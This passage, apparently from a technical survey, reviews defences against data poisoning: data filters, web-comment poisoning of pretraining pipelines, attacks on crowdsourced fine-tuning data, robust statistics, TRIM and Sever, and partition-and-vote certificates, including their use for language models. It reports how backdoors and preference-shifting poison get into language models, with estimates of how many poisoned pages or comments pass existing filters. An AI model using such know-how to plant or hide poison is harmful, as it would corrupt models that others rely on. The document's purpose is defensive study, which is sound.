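Even 0.01% is a demanding standard. The neighbour-based filter of Peri and colleagues, one of the more precise ones described so far, discarded 0.6% of clean images in its better test. TraceGuard, which Li and colleagues designed for defenders who don't know whether their data contain poison, removed at least 5% of the data in unpoisoned collections. In this pool, 5% would be about 480 million documents.

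How much the false positives matter depends on what the developer does with them. Discarding a random 1% of the pool would be a small loss compared with what the quality filters remove, and O'Brien and colleagues discarded 8.42% of their documents with no measured harm to general ability. A developer could therefore use a crude filter if it knew which rule would catch the poison. False positives matter more when they fall mainly on rare and valuable text, or when somebody has to confirm that an attack took place. Checking 967,000 false positives at a minute each would take about 16,000 hours, and only 250 poisoned documents would be flagged alongside them.

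### Poison in web comments

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much poisoned text gets through an existing pipeline when automated accounts post it in the comment sections of other people's websites. Without posting anything on live sites, they took pages from a recent Common Crawl collection, replaced real comments with attack text averaging 37.5 words, and ran the pages through filters from the Olmo 3 pipeline.

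| Stage | Share of the remaining pages that pass |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| The page passes the rule-based filters | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All stages together | 0.13% |

The three filters together passed 5.5% of the poisoned pages that reached them, so an attacker would have to plant about 18 times as many comments to get the same number through. But the filters rejected most pages whether or not they were poisoned. They passed 7.2% of pages with their original comments, and Graf and colleagues did not consider the difference significant.

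They combined their estimate with the 250 documents of Souly and colleagues and concluded that an attacker would need to try between 100,000 and a million web pages, which automated posting could manage. They probably underestimated the difficulty of the attack. The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, whereas a 37-word comment has about 50, and nobody has shown that 250 such comments are enough. The estimate also leaves out any protection against automated posting that isn't visible in a page's code.

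In a separate test of how comments affect models, Graf and colleagues trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text. The text contained small amounts of poison that promoted one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. With poison at 0.001% of the tokens, the largest model favoured the attacker's choice in 63.7% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. That is about half a million poisoned tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments of typical length. Fine-tuning on clean data reduced the gap from 11.2 percentage points to 2.3. At the highest poison rate, larger models generally kept less of the effect than smaller ones.

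This looks inconsistent with *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, where the backdoors survived clean training. One possible reason is that a general preference affects ordinary answers, which fine-tuning changes, while a backdoor depends on a trigger that the fine-tuning examples don't contain. The models and the kinds of poison also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Graf and colleagues also had a model rewrite the web text before training. Rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions but preserved about two thirds of the planted claims. This is expected, since a faithful rewrite keeps the meaning. Paraphrasing similarly weakened Phantom Transfer without stopping it.

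### Filters on fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning datasets often contain only thousands of examples, so a filter can examine each one much more closely. Some examples come from users or outside contributors, any of whom could be an attacker. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) added 100 poison examples to 5,040 benign ones from a mathematics dataset. The poison was meant to make the fine-tuned model reveal other contributors' questions, but each example read like an ordinary exchange about mathematics.

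They tested three detectors of unusual text (CVDD, DATE and SIK) on the instructions, the responses and both together. Each detector flagged the most unusual 2% of texts. They also had a language model judge every example on criteria such as relevance, safety and privacy.

| Filter | Text examined | Flagged texts that were poison | Poison caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD | Responses | 36.9% | 38.8% |
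| CVDD | Both together | 13.6% | 14.3% |
| CVDD | Instructions | 0% | 0% |
| DATE | Instructions | 2.0% | 40.0% |
| DATE | Responses, or both together | 0% | 0% |
| SIK | Responses | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| SIK | Instructions, or both together | 0% | 0% |
| Language-model judge | Both together | 1.7% | 4.1% |

Poison made up about 2% of the data, so about 2% of the examples flagged by a random filter would be poison. Only CVDD clearly did better, and its best version still missed more than 60% of the poison. The 40% for DATE is misleading because Furukawa and Oprea removed duplicate texts before each test. Judging by the figures, this left only about five distinct poison instructions, of which DATE flagged two.

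The detectors' 2% cut-off also matched the true share of poison, an advantage a real defender wouldn't have. But the test covered only one attack on one dataset and did not include filters built specifically for poison, such as spectral signatures. It is good evidence that general-purpose detectors of odd text are not enough, but weaker evidence about filters as a whole.

False positives matter less at this scale, because one person could read all 5,140 examples in about 86 hours, at a minute each. But the reader would need to know what to look for, and the judge did no better than chance even with the text of every example.

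### Controlling the sources

Developers can also control where the data come from, instead of trying to recognize poison in the text. The main proposals for doing this at web scale go back to 2023 work by Carlini and colleagues on lapsed domains and Wikipedia snapshots. One is to publish a hash of each image, so that developers can check that a downloaded copy matches the original. Another is for the publisher to digitally sign a snapshot of a whole archive, which allows the same check. Neither method detects poison that was already there when the publisher collected the data.

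Delayed collection can protect against short-lived tampering. A publisher of Wikipedia snapshots could record the pages, wait a few days, and leave out any edits that editors had reversed in the meantime, so that an attacker's last-minute edit would not reach the training data. The delay helps only if someone uses it to make corrections. The newest web pages in *Olmo 3* were about a year old when the report appeared, but their age alone would not remove tampering, because a crawl preserves each page as it stood on the day of collection.

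One rule in that pipeline may help a late attacker: among near-identical documents, it keeps the one that Common Crawl collected most recently. If an attacker added a comment to a page after earlier crawls had captured a clean copy, the version with the comment would presumably be kept. Graf and colleagues instead propose comparing successive copies of a page and treating text that visitors added in between as riskier.

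They also suggest removing comments before training or filtering them separately, and giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in. Websites could help by requiring accounts and limiting how fast one visitor can post. About 85% of the pages with comment sections in their sample ran on WordPress, so changes to that one platform could block much of this route. However, removing comments would also remove some useful discussion from the training data, and the attacker could look for another way to poison it.

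Advertisers, like commenters, can place text on other people's pages, but Graf and colleagues found that advertisements were not a workable way to get text into this kind of corpus. Common Crawl saves a page's code without running it, and the advertisements load only when a browser runs that code.

A careful snapshot of one source can cover very little of the training data. Wikipedia, for example, supplies 0.067% of the documents in the Olmo 3 pool, while Common Crawl supplies about 97%. As of July 2026, Graf and colleagues still presented their measures for the rest of the web as proposals, and wrote that current pipelines mostly judge whole documents without separating a page's own text from text added by visitors. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* recommends preferring trusted sources and giving less weight to anonymous web text, but describes monitoring the behavior of deployed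 agents as more practical because nobody can guarantee clean data.

### Real incidents

The attacks on language models described here were experiments. Souly and colleagues point out that they did not demonstrate a complete attack, from planting text on the web to misbehaviour in a finished assistant. The real cases on NIST's list, such as Tay, involved systems that kept learning from their users. Carlini and colleagues found no sign of real attacks in the two image collections they searched.

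The lack of known cases is only modestly reassuring. A few hundred poisoned documents are as hard for a person to find in a corpus as they are for a filter, and a backdoor may go unnoticed until somebody uses the trigger. Open projects also publish their filters, so an attacker can test a text against them before posting it. Graf and colleagues worry that developers of models in less common languages are more exposed, because an attacker can more easily supply a large share of the available text.

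The defender has one advantage from acting after the attacker. As Souly and colleagues note, the attacker must choose the poison first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the trained model. A developer who keeps a copy of the corpus can search it again when a better filter appears or when somebody reports a suspicious trigger.

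## Robust learning: keeping the data and limiting their influence

Filtering requires identifying which examples are poisoned, and missing a few hundred may be enough to allow a backdoor. Robust learning mostly avoids this step by training on data that may contain poison, using a method that limits how much any small part of the data can change the result. Statisticians developed the idea to handle accidental errors, and much of it also applies to deliberate attacks.

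### The mean, the trimmed mean and the median

Peter Huber and Frank Hampel worked out much of the theory of robust statistics in the 1960s and 1970s. The theory includes two measures of how easily bad data can move an estimate.

The breakdown point is the smallest share of the data that an attacker must control to push the estimate as far as they like. For the mean, one point is enough, however many clean points there are. For the median, the attacker needs half of the data, because the middle value stays within the range of the clean values as long as those are the majority. A trimmed mean discards a fixed share of the values at each end and averages the rest, and its breakdown point is that share.

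The influence function describes what a very small amount of contamination does when all of it lies at one value x:

$$\mathrm{IF}(x)=\lim_{t\to 0}\frac{T\big((1-t)F+t\,\delta_x\big)-T(F)}{t}$$

Here F is the distribution of the clean data, T is the estimate calculated from it, t is the share of contamination, and δ_x is a distribution with all its mass at x. For the mean, the influence is x minus the mean, which has no upper limit. For the median of standard normal data, it is about 1.25 for any x above the median and about −1.25 for any x below it. Adding a high value moves the middle position by half a place, no matter how high the value is.

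In the earlier example of 1,000 standard normal values and 30 poison values at 1,000, the median lies between the 515th and 516th of the 1,030 values. All the poison is at the top, so these are also the 515th and 516th clean values. In a standard normal distribution, 51.5% of values lie below 0.038, so the median moves from 0 to about 0.04. It would move no further if the poison were at a million. The table compares the three estimates.

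| Estimate | Breakdown point | Greatest influence of a point | Shift from 30 values at 1,000 | Shift from 30 values at 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | One point | Unlimited | 29 | 29,126 |
| Trimmed mean, 5% off each end | 5% | 1.8 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Median | 50% | 1.25 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The median is more robust than the mean but somewhat less precise. On 1,000 clean values, chance alone typically puts the median off by about 0.04 and the mean by about 0.03. For both, more data would reduce this chance error but not the shift that the poison causes.

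The trimmed mean filters the data and then takes an ordinary average, so sanitization and robust learning are not sharply distinct. The filter removes values by rank, so a few extreme values cannot stretch its limits as they can stretch a cut-off based on the standard deviation.

### A limit that no learner can beat

How much poison could any method withstand? Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, studied an attacker with unlimited computing power who knows the correct rule and the state of the learning algorithm. Each training example has a probability β of being whatever the attacker wants. The learner has to find a rule that makes errors on less than a fraction α of each class, whatever the clean data look like. Kearns and Li proved that this is impossible unless

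$$\beta<\frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}.$$

The proof constructs two situations that produce identical training data. In terms of email, it goes like this:

1. Personal letters are always legitimate and scams are always spam. Under rule A, invoices are legitimate and newsletters are spam. Under rule B, newsletters are legitimate and invoices are spam.
2. If rule A is correct, invoices make up a fraction α of legitimate mail, and newsletters make up a fraction α of spam. If rule B is correct, the two swap places.
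3. If rule A is correct, the attacker supplies newsletters labelled legitimate and invoices labelled spam. If rule B is correct, the attacker does the opposite.
4. Under rule A, the examples labelled legitimate then contain a share (1 − β)α of invoices, which are honest, and a share β of newsletters, which are poison. Under rule B, those two shares are the other way round.
5. If β = α/(1 + α), the two shares are equal. The same is true of the examples labelled spam, so the training data look the same under both rules.
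6. Whatever the learner decides about invoices is wrong under one of the rules, and there it gets a fraction α of a class wrong.

An attacker who controls a larger share can simply supply honest examples some of the time.

For an error rate of 10%, the limit on β is about 9.1%. The limit is simpler in terms of the contamination fraction ε = β/(1 − β). At the limit, ε equals α, so ε has to be smaller than the defender's target error rate. At ε = 0.03, no learner can guarantee an error rate below 3%. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* notes that the limit holds however many examples the learner has.

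This limit is for the worst case, and real data may be less harmful. Random mistakes are less harmful: Kearns and Li note that, for some kinds of rule, a learner can cope with random mislabelling at any rate below one half. They also show that the limit is roughly the right size, because a learner with enough data can reach the target whenever β is below α/4 by picking the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples. Finding that rule may take impractically long, however.

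The limit is much tighter for a learner that sees only one class, such as the many network monitors trained only on normal traffic. Suppose a network has ten rare kinds of normal event, each making up 1% of normal traffic, and an attacker adds an eleventh kind, the attack, to the training data at about the same rate. All eleven then look alike to the monitor. If it accepts them all, it misses the attack, and if it rejects them all, it raises false alarms on 10% of normal traffic. Accepting only some would be a guess. The attacker needs only about 1% poison, while a learner with both classes might in principle withstand 9.1%. For rules that require every yes-or-no condition in a list to hold, Kearns and Li prove that the tolerable share is below α/(n − 1), where α is the target error rate and n is the number of features. With 100 features and a 10% target, that is about one example in a thousand.

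### Estimating a mean in many dimensions

The median does not extend easily to data with many dimensions. The 30 poison points with the value 1 in all 10,000 dimensions passed a sphere filter and moved the mean by 2.9. If we take the median separately in each dimension, they move it by 0.038 in every dimension, a total distance of 3.8, which is further than they moved the mean.

Better generalizations of the median existed, but nobody could compute them efficiently. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) describes this trade-off between robustness and speed as a long-standing problem in statistics, and says that the usual shortcuts worked poorly in high dimensions. In 2016, two groups published efficient methods, in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues) and *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and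 Covariance* (Lai, Rao and Vempala).

The key fact, on which spectral signatures also rely, is that poison cannot move the mean without also increasing the variance. Suppose the poison points have an average that lies a distance Δ from the clean average. They move the overall mean by εΔ/(1 + ε), and the gap between the two groups adds εΔ²/(1 + ε)² to the variance along the line that joins them. Combining the two gives

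$$\text{shift of the mean}=\sqrt{\varepsilon\times\text{added variance}}.$$

In the example, the shift is 2.9 and ε is 0.03, so the added variance is about 283. The clean data have a variance of about 1 in that direction.

A defender can use this in a loop:

1. Find the direction in which the data vary most.
2. If the variance there is no larger than clean data could produce, stop and return the mean.
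3. Otherwise, measure how far each point lies from the centre along that direction, and discard points at random, with a higher chance for those further out.
4. Go back to step 1 with the points that remain.

If step 3 removes each point with probability proportional to its squared distance, the loop tends to remove more poison than clean data. Clean points can account for only an ordinary amount of variance, so when the total is far above that, most of the squared distance comes from the poison. The number of clean points removed is therefore unlikely to be much larger than the number of poison points.

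Suppose the loop stops when no direction has a variance above 2. By the formula, the poison still in the data can shift the mean by at most √(0.03 × 2), or about 0.25. Losing clean points can add an error of similar size. The limit on the shift doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, whereas a sphere filter would allow a shift of 2.9 in 10,000 dimensions and 8.7 in the 89,527 dimensions of the IMDB reviews.

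The limit is tighter if the clean data follow a bell curve whose spread is known. The defender can then notice much smaller increases in variance, and the error falls to

$$O\!\big(\varepsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}\big),$$

where O(·) hides a constant factor. At ε = 0.03 the expression in brackets is about 0.06, not far from the 0.04 by which the same share of poison moves a median in one dimension. Lai, Rao and Vempala's bounds do depend on the dimension, but only slightly. When the clean data vary equally in all directions, they are within a factor of about √(log d) of the best possible, where d is the number of dimensions. That factor is about 3 in 10,000 dimensions.

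These guarantees need plenty of data. With only 1,000 clean points in 10,000 dimensions, chance alone produces a variance of about 17 in some direction, and an attack that adds less than that could pass unnoticed. The defender also must know roughly how much clean data vary.

### Applying the idea to training

Training a more complicated model also involves a mean, since training stops when the average gradient over the data is zero. If an attacker wants training to stop at bad parameters, where the clean examples have average gradient g, the poisoned examples must cancel g. There are only ε times as many poisoned examples as clean ones, so the poison gradients must average −g/ε. At ε = 0.03, that average is about 33 times as large as the clean one and points in the opposite direction.

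*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) looks for that pull. It trains the model in the usual way, calculates every example's gradient, and finds the direction in which the gradients vary most. It then removes the examples with the most extreme gradients in that direction and repeats the process until no example stands out. Every round either removes at least one example or ends the process, so it always finishes. Crowding the poison points together defeated the nearest-neighbour filter but should not help against *Sever*, which is designed to find groups of similar gradients.

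The paper proves that, with probability at least 9/10, the final model's average gradient on the clean data is close to zero. It differs from zero by at most order σ₀√ε, where σ₀ bounds how much the clean gradients vary, plus the training method's own inaccuracy. This has the same form as the limit of √(0.03 × 2) on the mean. When the loss has a single low point, as in many simple models, a small gradient usually means that the model is near the best one. The guarantee is much less useful for neural networks, which can have a gradient close to zero at many parameter settings, some of them bad.

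TRIM, the regression defence that Carnerero-Cano and colleagues later retested, applies a similar loop to the loss. It comes from Jagielski and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*. The defender supplies a guess ε̂ at the contamination fraction, and *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) sets out the steps that follow:

1. Pick a random subset containing 1/(1 + ε̂) of the points and fit a model to it.
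2. Calculate that model's loss on every point.
3. Keep the same number of points as before, choosing those with the lowest loss, and fit the model again.
4. Repeat until the total loss stops falling.

Jagielski and colleagues report that TRIM's average squared error was within 1% of the error of a model trained on unpoisoned data for every attack, model and dataset they tried. This result is very strong, but it depends on the attacks used, and the stealthier ones in the later retest got past TRIM.

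TRIM also depends heavily on the defender's guess of the ratio of poison to clean data. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 clean values near 0 and 30 poison values at 1,000. With the correct guess of 0.03, TRIM discards exactly the poison. With a guess of 0.02, it keeps about ten of the poison values, which move the mean to roughly 10. If the guess is too high, TRIM discards clean data along with the poison. The 2020 paper tested guesses from 0 to 0.10 on poisoned datasets and found that errors in either direction made predictions worse.

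Sever and TRIM both discard points, so they could also be called filters. The main difference from the filters that Koh and colleagues defeated is that Sever and TRIM repeat the removal after each round of training, so poison that distorted the first model is less likely to distort the next.

### Partition and vote

Another approach doesn't require the defender to know what poisoned data look like. In *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020), the defender splits the training data into k separate parts, trains one model on each, and takes the models' most common answer. Adding or deleting a training example can affect only the part that contains it, and so only one of the k answers.

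For this to work, the part an example goes into must depend only on that example. If the defender assigned examples to parts in rotation, an attacker could insert one at the start and change every part. Levine and Feizi add up an image's pixel values, divide by k, and use the remainder to choose the part. They also fix the order of the examples and the random numbers used in training, so the same part always produces the same model.

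Suppose 50 models vote on a photograph, with 30 votes for "cat", 12 for "dog" and 8 for other labels. In the worst case, each poison example changes one vote from "cat" to "dog", which reduces the lead of 18 by two. After eight poison examples "cat" still leads, 22 to 20. After nine, there is a tie, which the method settles by a fixed order of the labels. The photograph is therefore safe against nine poison examples if "cat" comes before "dog" in that order, and against eight if it doesn't. In general, the certificate is

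$$\bar\rho=\left\lfloor\frac{n_c-\max_{c'\neq c}\big(n_{c'}+\mathbb 1[c'<c]\big)}{2}\right\rfloor,$$

where n_c is the number of votes for the winning label c, n_{c'} is the number for another label, and the term in square brackets adds 1 if c' would win a tie. Inserting or deleting an example uses up one unit of the attacker's budget. Altering an example counts as a deletion and an insertion, because the altered version may land in a different part.

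This certificate applies to one prediction at a time, whereas those of Steinhardt and colleagues limit a model's average loss. It holds for neural networks and for any attack within the budget. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that it also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger would not fool models trained without poisoned data. The tennis balls fail that condition because they already mislead ordinary networks.

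Cretu and colleagues' micro-models have much the same structure, but they voted on which training data to keep. Levine and Feizi's models vote on the final predictions, so the defender has to keep and run all of them. But the defender doesn't need to assume that attacks are brief, because the certificate depends only on the number of poison examples.

### The price of the certificate

Splitting the data leaves each model with very little to train on. The table shows results for handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions at which half of the test images are still both correctly classified and certified.

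| Dataset (training images) | Models | Accuracy of a single model | Accuracy of the vote | Poison withstood on half the test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (60,000) | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000) | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | – |
| Traffic signs (39,209) | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
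| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

With k models, no certificate can exceed k/2, which is a reason to use many models. On CIFAR-10, though, 1,000 models would have only 50 photographs each, and even their combined vote is wrong more than half the time. The best CIFAR-10 result guarantees half of the test images against nine poison images, or 0.018% of the training set, but its accuracy is 70%, compared with 92% to 93% for the ordinary networks in Tran and colleagues' experiments.

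The certificates improve a lot if the attacker can change only labels. The defender can then train every model on all of the images without their labels, and split only the labels among the models. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, this gave 89% accuracy, and the predictions for half of the test images were certified to withstand 392 changed training labels.

That result fits *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), which proposes that if a learner needs n clean examples to get some prediction right, a training set of N examples can withstand only about N/n poison points. Partition and vote roughly reaches this limit, since the defender can split the data into N/n parts of n examples each. If the conjecture holds, partition and vote with the most data-efficient learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, so larger certificates would have to come mainly from models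 that learn from fewer examples.

Researchers have since improved the voting. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each example to train several models, according to a fixed plan. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round of voting between the two leading labels. Suppose 20 of 50 models choose "cat", 18 choose "dog", and the other 12 votes are scattered. With a lead of two, the prediction is certified against one poison example at best. If ten of those 12 models prefer "cat" to "dog", the second round ends 30 to 20, and an attacker needs at least five poison examples to change that result. The certificate must also account for attacks that knock "cat" out in the first round. Rezaei and colleagues report gains in certified accuracy, the share of test inputs whose predictions are both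 correct and certified, of up to 4.8 percentage points on MNIST and 4.7 on CIFAR-10.

### Certificates in 2025 and 2026

*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) still described partition and vote as the state of the art among certified defences against general poisoning, but questioned the use of very many models. The usual certificate assumes that one changed label can flip a model's vote, which is very pessimistic when each model learns from thousands of labels. If ten models split seven to three and each would need 50 changed labels to switch, the attacker needs at least 100 to reach even a tie, whereas the usual certificate would guarantee the result against two changed labels at most.

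Mohgaonkar and colleagues calculated how many label changes each model could withstand. With ten models, the median number of label changes they certified over the CIFAR-10 test set was 26.5% higher than the usual method's median with 1,000 models. The exact calculation applies only to label attacks on idealized, infinitely wide networks. For networks of ordinary width, they used looser estimates.

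Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, train models on random samples of the data instead of fixed parts, and can also add noise to the images and labels. Averaging over many noisy versions makes the outcome less sensitive to small alterations, which helps when the attacker can change each image only slightly. Under that limit, they tested a backdoor trigger on MNIST-1-7, a task of telling handwritten 1s from 7s, and certified correct answers for more than 45% of test images with 2% of the training data poisoned. An earlier method that added noise without sampling certified almost no test images once more than 0.5% of the data was poisoned.

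The benefit fades quickly as the permitted change grows. On the full MNIST dataset, the noise made the certificates much larger when the attacker could alter each image by a distance of 1, but at a distance of 2 they were almost the same as with sampling alone. The method also requires training many models, which Rose and Oprea name as a limitation. They trained 10,000 for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

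*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the partition idea to networks of linked records, where the difficulty is making sure that one altered link affects only one part. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) instead calculates limits on where poisoned training could lead a single model, and presents this as a complement to voting.

### Language models

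Ghitu and Wicker (2026) applied partition and vote to language models in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token affects the ones after it, so a certificate for one token is useless if the attacker can change an earlier one. All the models therefore have to vote on each token before any of them can continue.

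The largest test used 500 copies of a model with about a billion parameters, each fine-tuned on 100 of 50,000 examples to choose the right software tool for a request. The copies' vote was correct 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to change the group's choice, which is almost the highest value possible with 500 models. But a certificate guarantees only that an answer won't change, and about a third of these answers were wrong to begin with.

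Running the 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per response, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Fine-tuning only the last three layers, so that the models could share the rest of the calculation, made this up to 5.9 times faster but lowered accuracy to 54% and the median certificate to 163.

Free text is harder to protect. Ghitu and Wicker split a dataset of human preferences between pairs of chatbot answers into 20 parts and trained versions of three models, with roughly one to four billion parameters, on these parts. Using the run-off vote, they could certify the first token of the answer against nine changed examples for 42% to 62% of prompts. On average, they could certify about the first eight tokens of an answer against one changed example, and about one token against nine. Certifying that an attacker cannot produce a particular harmful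 answer is easier, because most changes of wording are harmless. These certificates covered at least 20 tokens on average against one changed example.

The vote also helped against an actual attack far beyond what the certificates cover. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data so that the models would mention a chosen company, person or subject. In the worst case, a single model mentioned the target 48.9% of the time, while the vote of 20 models did so 5.7% of the time. Each of the 20 parts presumably contained about 10% poison, so no model was clean. The vote probably worked because it suppresses any wording that only a minority of the models favour at a given point in the text. If so, a stronger attack that made most of the models favour the attacker's wording would succeed.

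These guarantees cover only the fine-tuning data. All 500 models started from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor planted during pretraining would be in every one of them, and the vote would not remove it.

Extending the method to pretraining would be far more expensive. To withstand the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used, the winning token needs a lead of at least 501 votes, which requires at least 501 models. With exactly 501, all of them must agree. Splitting the 5.9 trillion tokens of the Olmo 3 mixture among 501 models would leave each with about 12 billion. At the 20 tokens per parameter that Souly and colleagues used, that would train a model of about 600 million parameters, the smallest size in their experiments.

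## Sanitization and robust learning compared

In 2010, Barreno and colleagues described two general strategies against causative attacks. A defender can remove malicious data from the training set or harden the learning algorithm so that malicious data do less damage. They presented their own filter, RONI, as an example of removal, and classed robust statistics and online prediction with experts as hardening.

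In that approach the defender runs several classifiers, the "experts", and gives more weight to those with better records. Suppose a mail provider combines three spam filters and learns the right answer after each message. Over 10,000 messages, the best of the three makes 200 mistakes. A standard way of adjusting the weights keeps the expected number of extra mistakes below

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{K}{2}\ln M},$$

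where K is the number of messages and M the number of experts. That is about 74 here, so the provider should expect at most 274 mistakes. The gap per message shrinks towards zero as more mail arrives, even if an attacker controls all of it. But the guarantee only compares the combination with its best member. If the attacker has spoiled all three filters, the best one may still be bad.

### How surveys divide the defences

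In their 2022 survey, Cinà and colleagues sorted more than 70 defences, mostly for image classifiers, into six classes. Training data sanitization and robust training match the two strategies of 2010. Three other classes apply to a trained model. Model inspection checks it for a backdoor, model sanitization tries to remove the backdoor, and trigger reconstruction works out what the trigger looks like. The sixth, test data sanitization, looks for triggers in the inputs the model receives in use.

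Sanitization requires access to the training data, whereas robust training also requires control of the learning algorithm. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, point out that a defender who doesn't control the data cannot sanitize them, and that a defender who outsources training cannot make it robust. Someone who buys a finished model can do neither and has to rely on other classes of defense.

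The classes overlap. The 2022 survey lists RONI under robust training, although its inventors called it removal. It lists spectral signatures under sanitization and activation clustering under model inspection, although both look for unusual groups among a network's representations. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) instead sorts defences by whether they act during or after training. It reports that most training-time defences remain largely ineffective against clean-label or stealthy backdoors. This seems slightly overstated, because the filter of Peri and colleagues removed nearly all the clean-label poison in their tests, though those attackers were not trying to evade it.

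### Five points of comparison

| | Sanitization | Robust learning |
|---|---|---|
| What the defender must know | Often a rough value of ε, sometimes a clean reference set, and always something about how poison differs from clean data | Sometimes a rough value of ε or the normal spread of clean data; for partition and vote, neither |
| What the defender can guarantee | Usually nothing against an adaptive attacker | With some methods, a certificate up to a fixed amount of poison |
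| Cost on clean data | Lost examples | Lower accuracy, sometimes by a lot |
| Computing cost | Up to one extra training run for most filters, once per dataset | Extra work for every model, and for every answer if models vote |
| What is left afterwards | A dataset that others can reuse, and a list of suspects | Usually only a model |

Spectral signatures and SPECTRE both need an estimate of ε, the amount of poison, but so does TRIM, which chooses its points during training. This requirement therefore doesn't separate sanitization from robust learning very well. The need for a clean reference set separates them better. According to the 2022 survey, some filters need one and no robust training method does. However, RONI, which the survey classes as robust training, tests each candidate on examples whose labels the defender already knows.

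How well either strategy works can also depend on the kind of attack. Cinà and colleagues wrote in 2024 that, with a few exceptions, a defence works against only one attack, and the earlier survey found that researchers had tested only about one defence in six against different kinds of trigger. *Have You Poisoned My Data?* attributes the same weakness to both filters and robust training. Partition and vote is less specialized, because its certificate depends on the number of poison points and not on what they contain.

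Guarantees are the strongest argument for robust learning, but they may cover too few poison images. On CIFAR-10, partition and vote certified half of the test images against nine poison images. SPECTRE, a filter without a guarantee, removed backdoor attacks that used between 125 and 500 poison images on the same dataset, but adaptive attacks with 150 mislabelled images got past it. A defender who expects hundreds of poison images therefore has to choose between a guarantee that covers too few images and a filter without one. The sphere and slab filters do have a certificate, published in 2017, but it applies to simple classifiers and weakens when the data have many dimensions.

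Sanitization and robust learning also affect accuracy on clean data differently. A filter that discards 5% of a large, repetitive dataset may do no visible harm. Partition and vote discards nothing but can reduce accuracy a lot, because each model is trained on only a fraction of the data.

Sanitization and robust learning require computation at different times. Training 50 models on a fiftieth of the data each may take about as much computation as training one model on all of it, but all 50 must then answer every question. Most filters add no computation after training, and a company that trains ten models on one corpus needs to filter it only once. RONI takes more computation than most filters because it retrains repeatedly for each message.

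Sanitization produces a list of suspect examples. If the defender records who supplied each example, the list may lead to the accounts behind an attack, which the defender can then block or restrict. Cinà and colleagues recommend such audit trails as ordinary security practice. Removing the suspect examples can also protect later users of the dataset, whereas voting among models leaves the poison in place for the next person who trains on it. These advantages are smaller if the filter is poor, because honest contributors come under suspicion and everyone who reuses the dataset inherits the mistakes.

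### Methods that do both

Some methods remove points and train robustly at once. One of them, iterative trimmed loss minimization, alternates between choosing low-loss points and updating the model, much as TRIM does. Both look for a model and a subset of the data that suit each other:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \min_{w}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i),\qquad w_i\in\{0,1\},\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i=m$$

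Here N is the number of training points, m is the number the defender wants to keep, and w_i indicates whether point i is included. An ordinary filter fixes every w_i before the final training run. A trimming method keeps revising them, so a point dropped in one round can return in the next. At the end the defender has both a model, θ, and a record, w, of which points were dropped as suspect. If w_i may take any value between 0 and 1, the defender can reduce the influence of a doubtful point instead of dropping it.

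Researchers often turn sanitization methods into robust learning methods, and vice versa. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) uses Cognitive Distillation, which flags suspicious training examples. Instead of making the trained model unlearn the flagged examples, the researchers deleted the most suspicious 15% and retrained from scratch. *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects* (2024) classifies EPIc, a method by Yang and colleagues that drops examples with isolated gradients, as robust training. That label is reasonable because EPIc drops examples during training and leaves the dataset unchanged. For a defender, the practical question is probably whether a dropped example stays out when another model is trained.

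### When finding poison and resisting it are one problem

Sanitization and robust learning may be connected by more than shared techniques. Most defences against backdoors delete suspicious examples, and Manoj and Blum asked whether a learner could avoid doing so. They proved that, under certain assumptions, a method for sanitizing the data can be turned into a method for learning robustly without deleting examples, and vice versa.

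Their own example is a spam filter. The attacker takes spam, adds an invisible character, and labels it legitimate. Suppose the defender knows that the trigger, if there is one, must be one of 50 such characters. The robust loss counts an email as an error if the model gets it wrong in any version, with or without a trigger:

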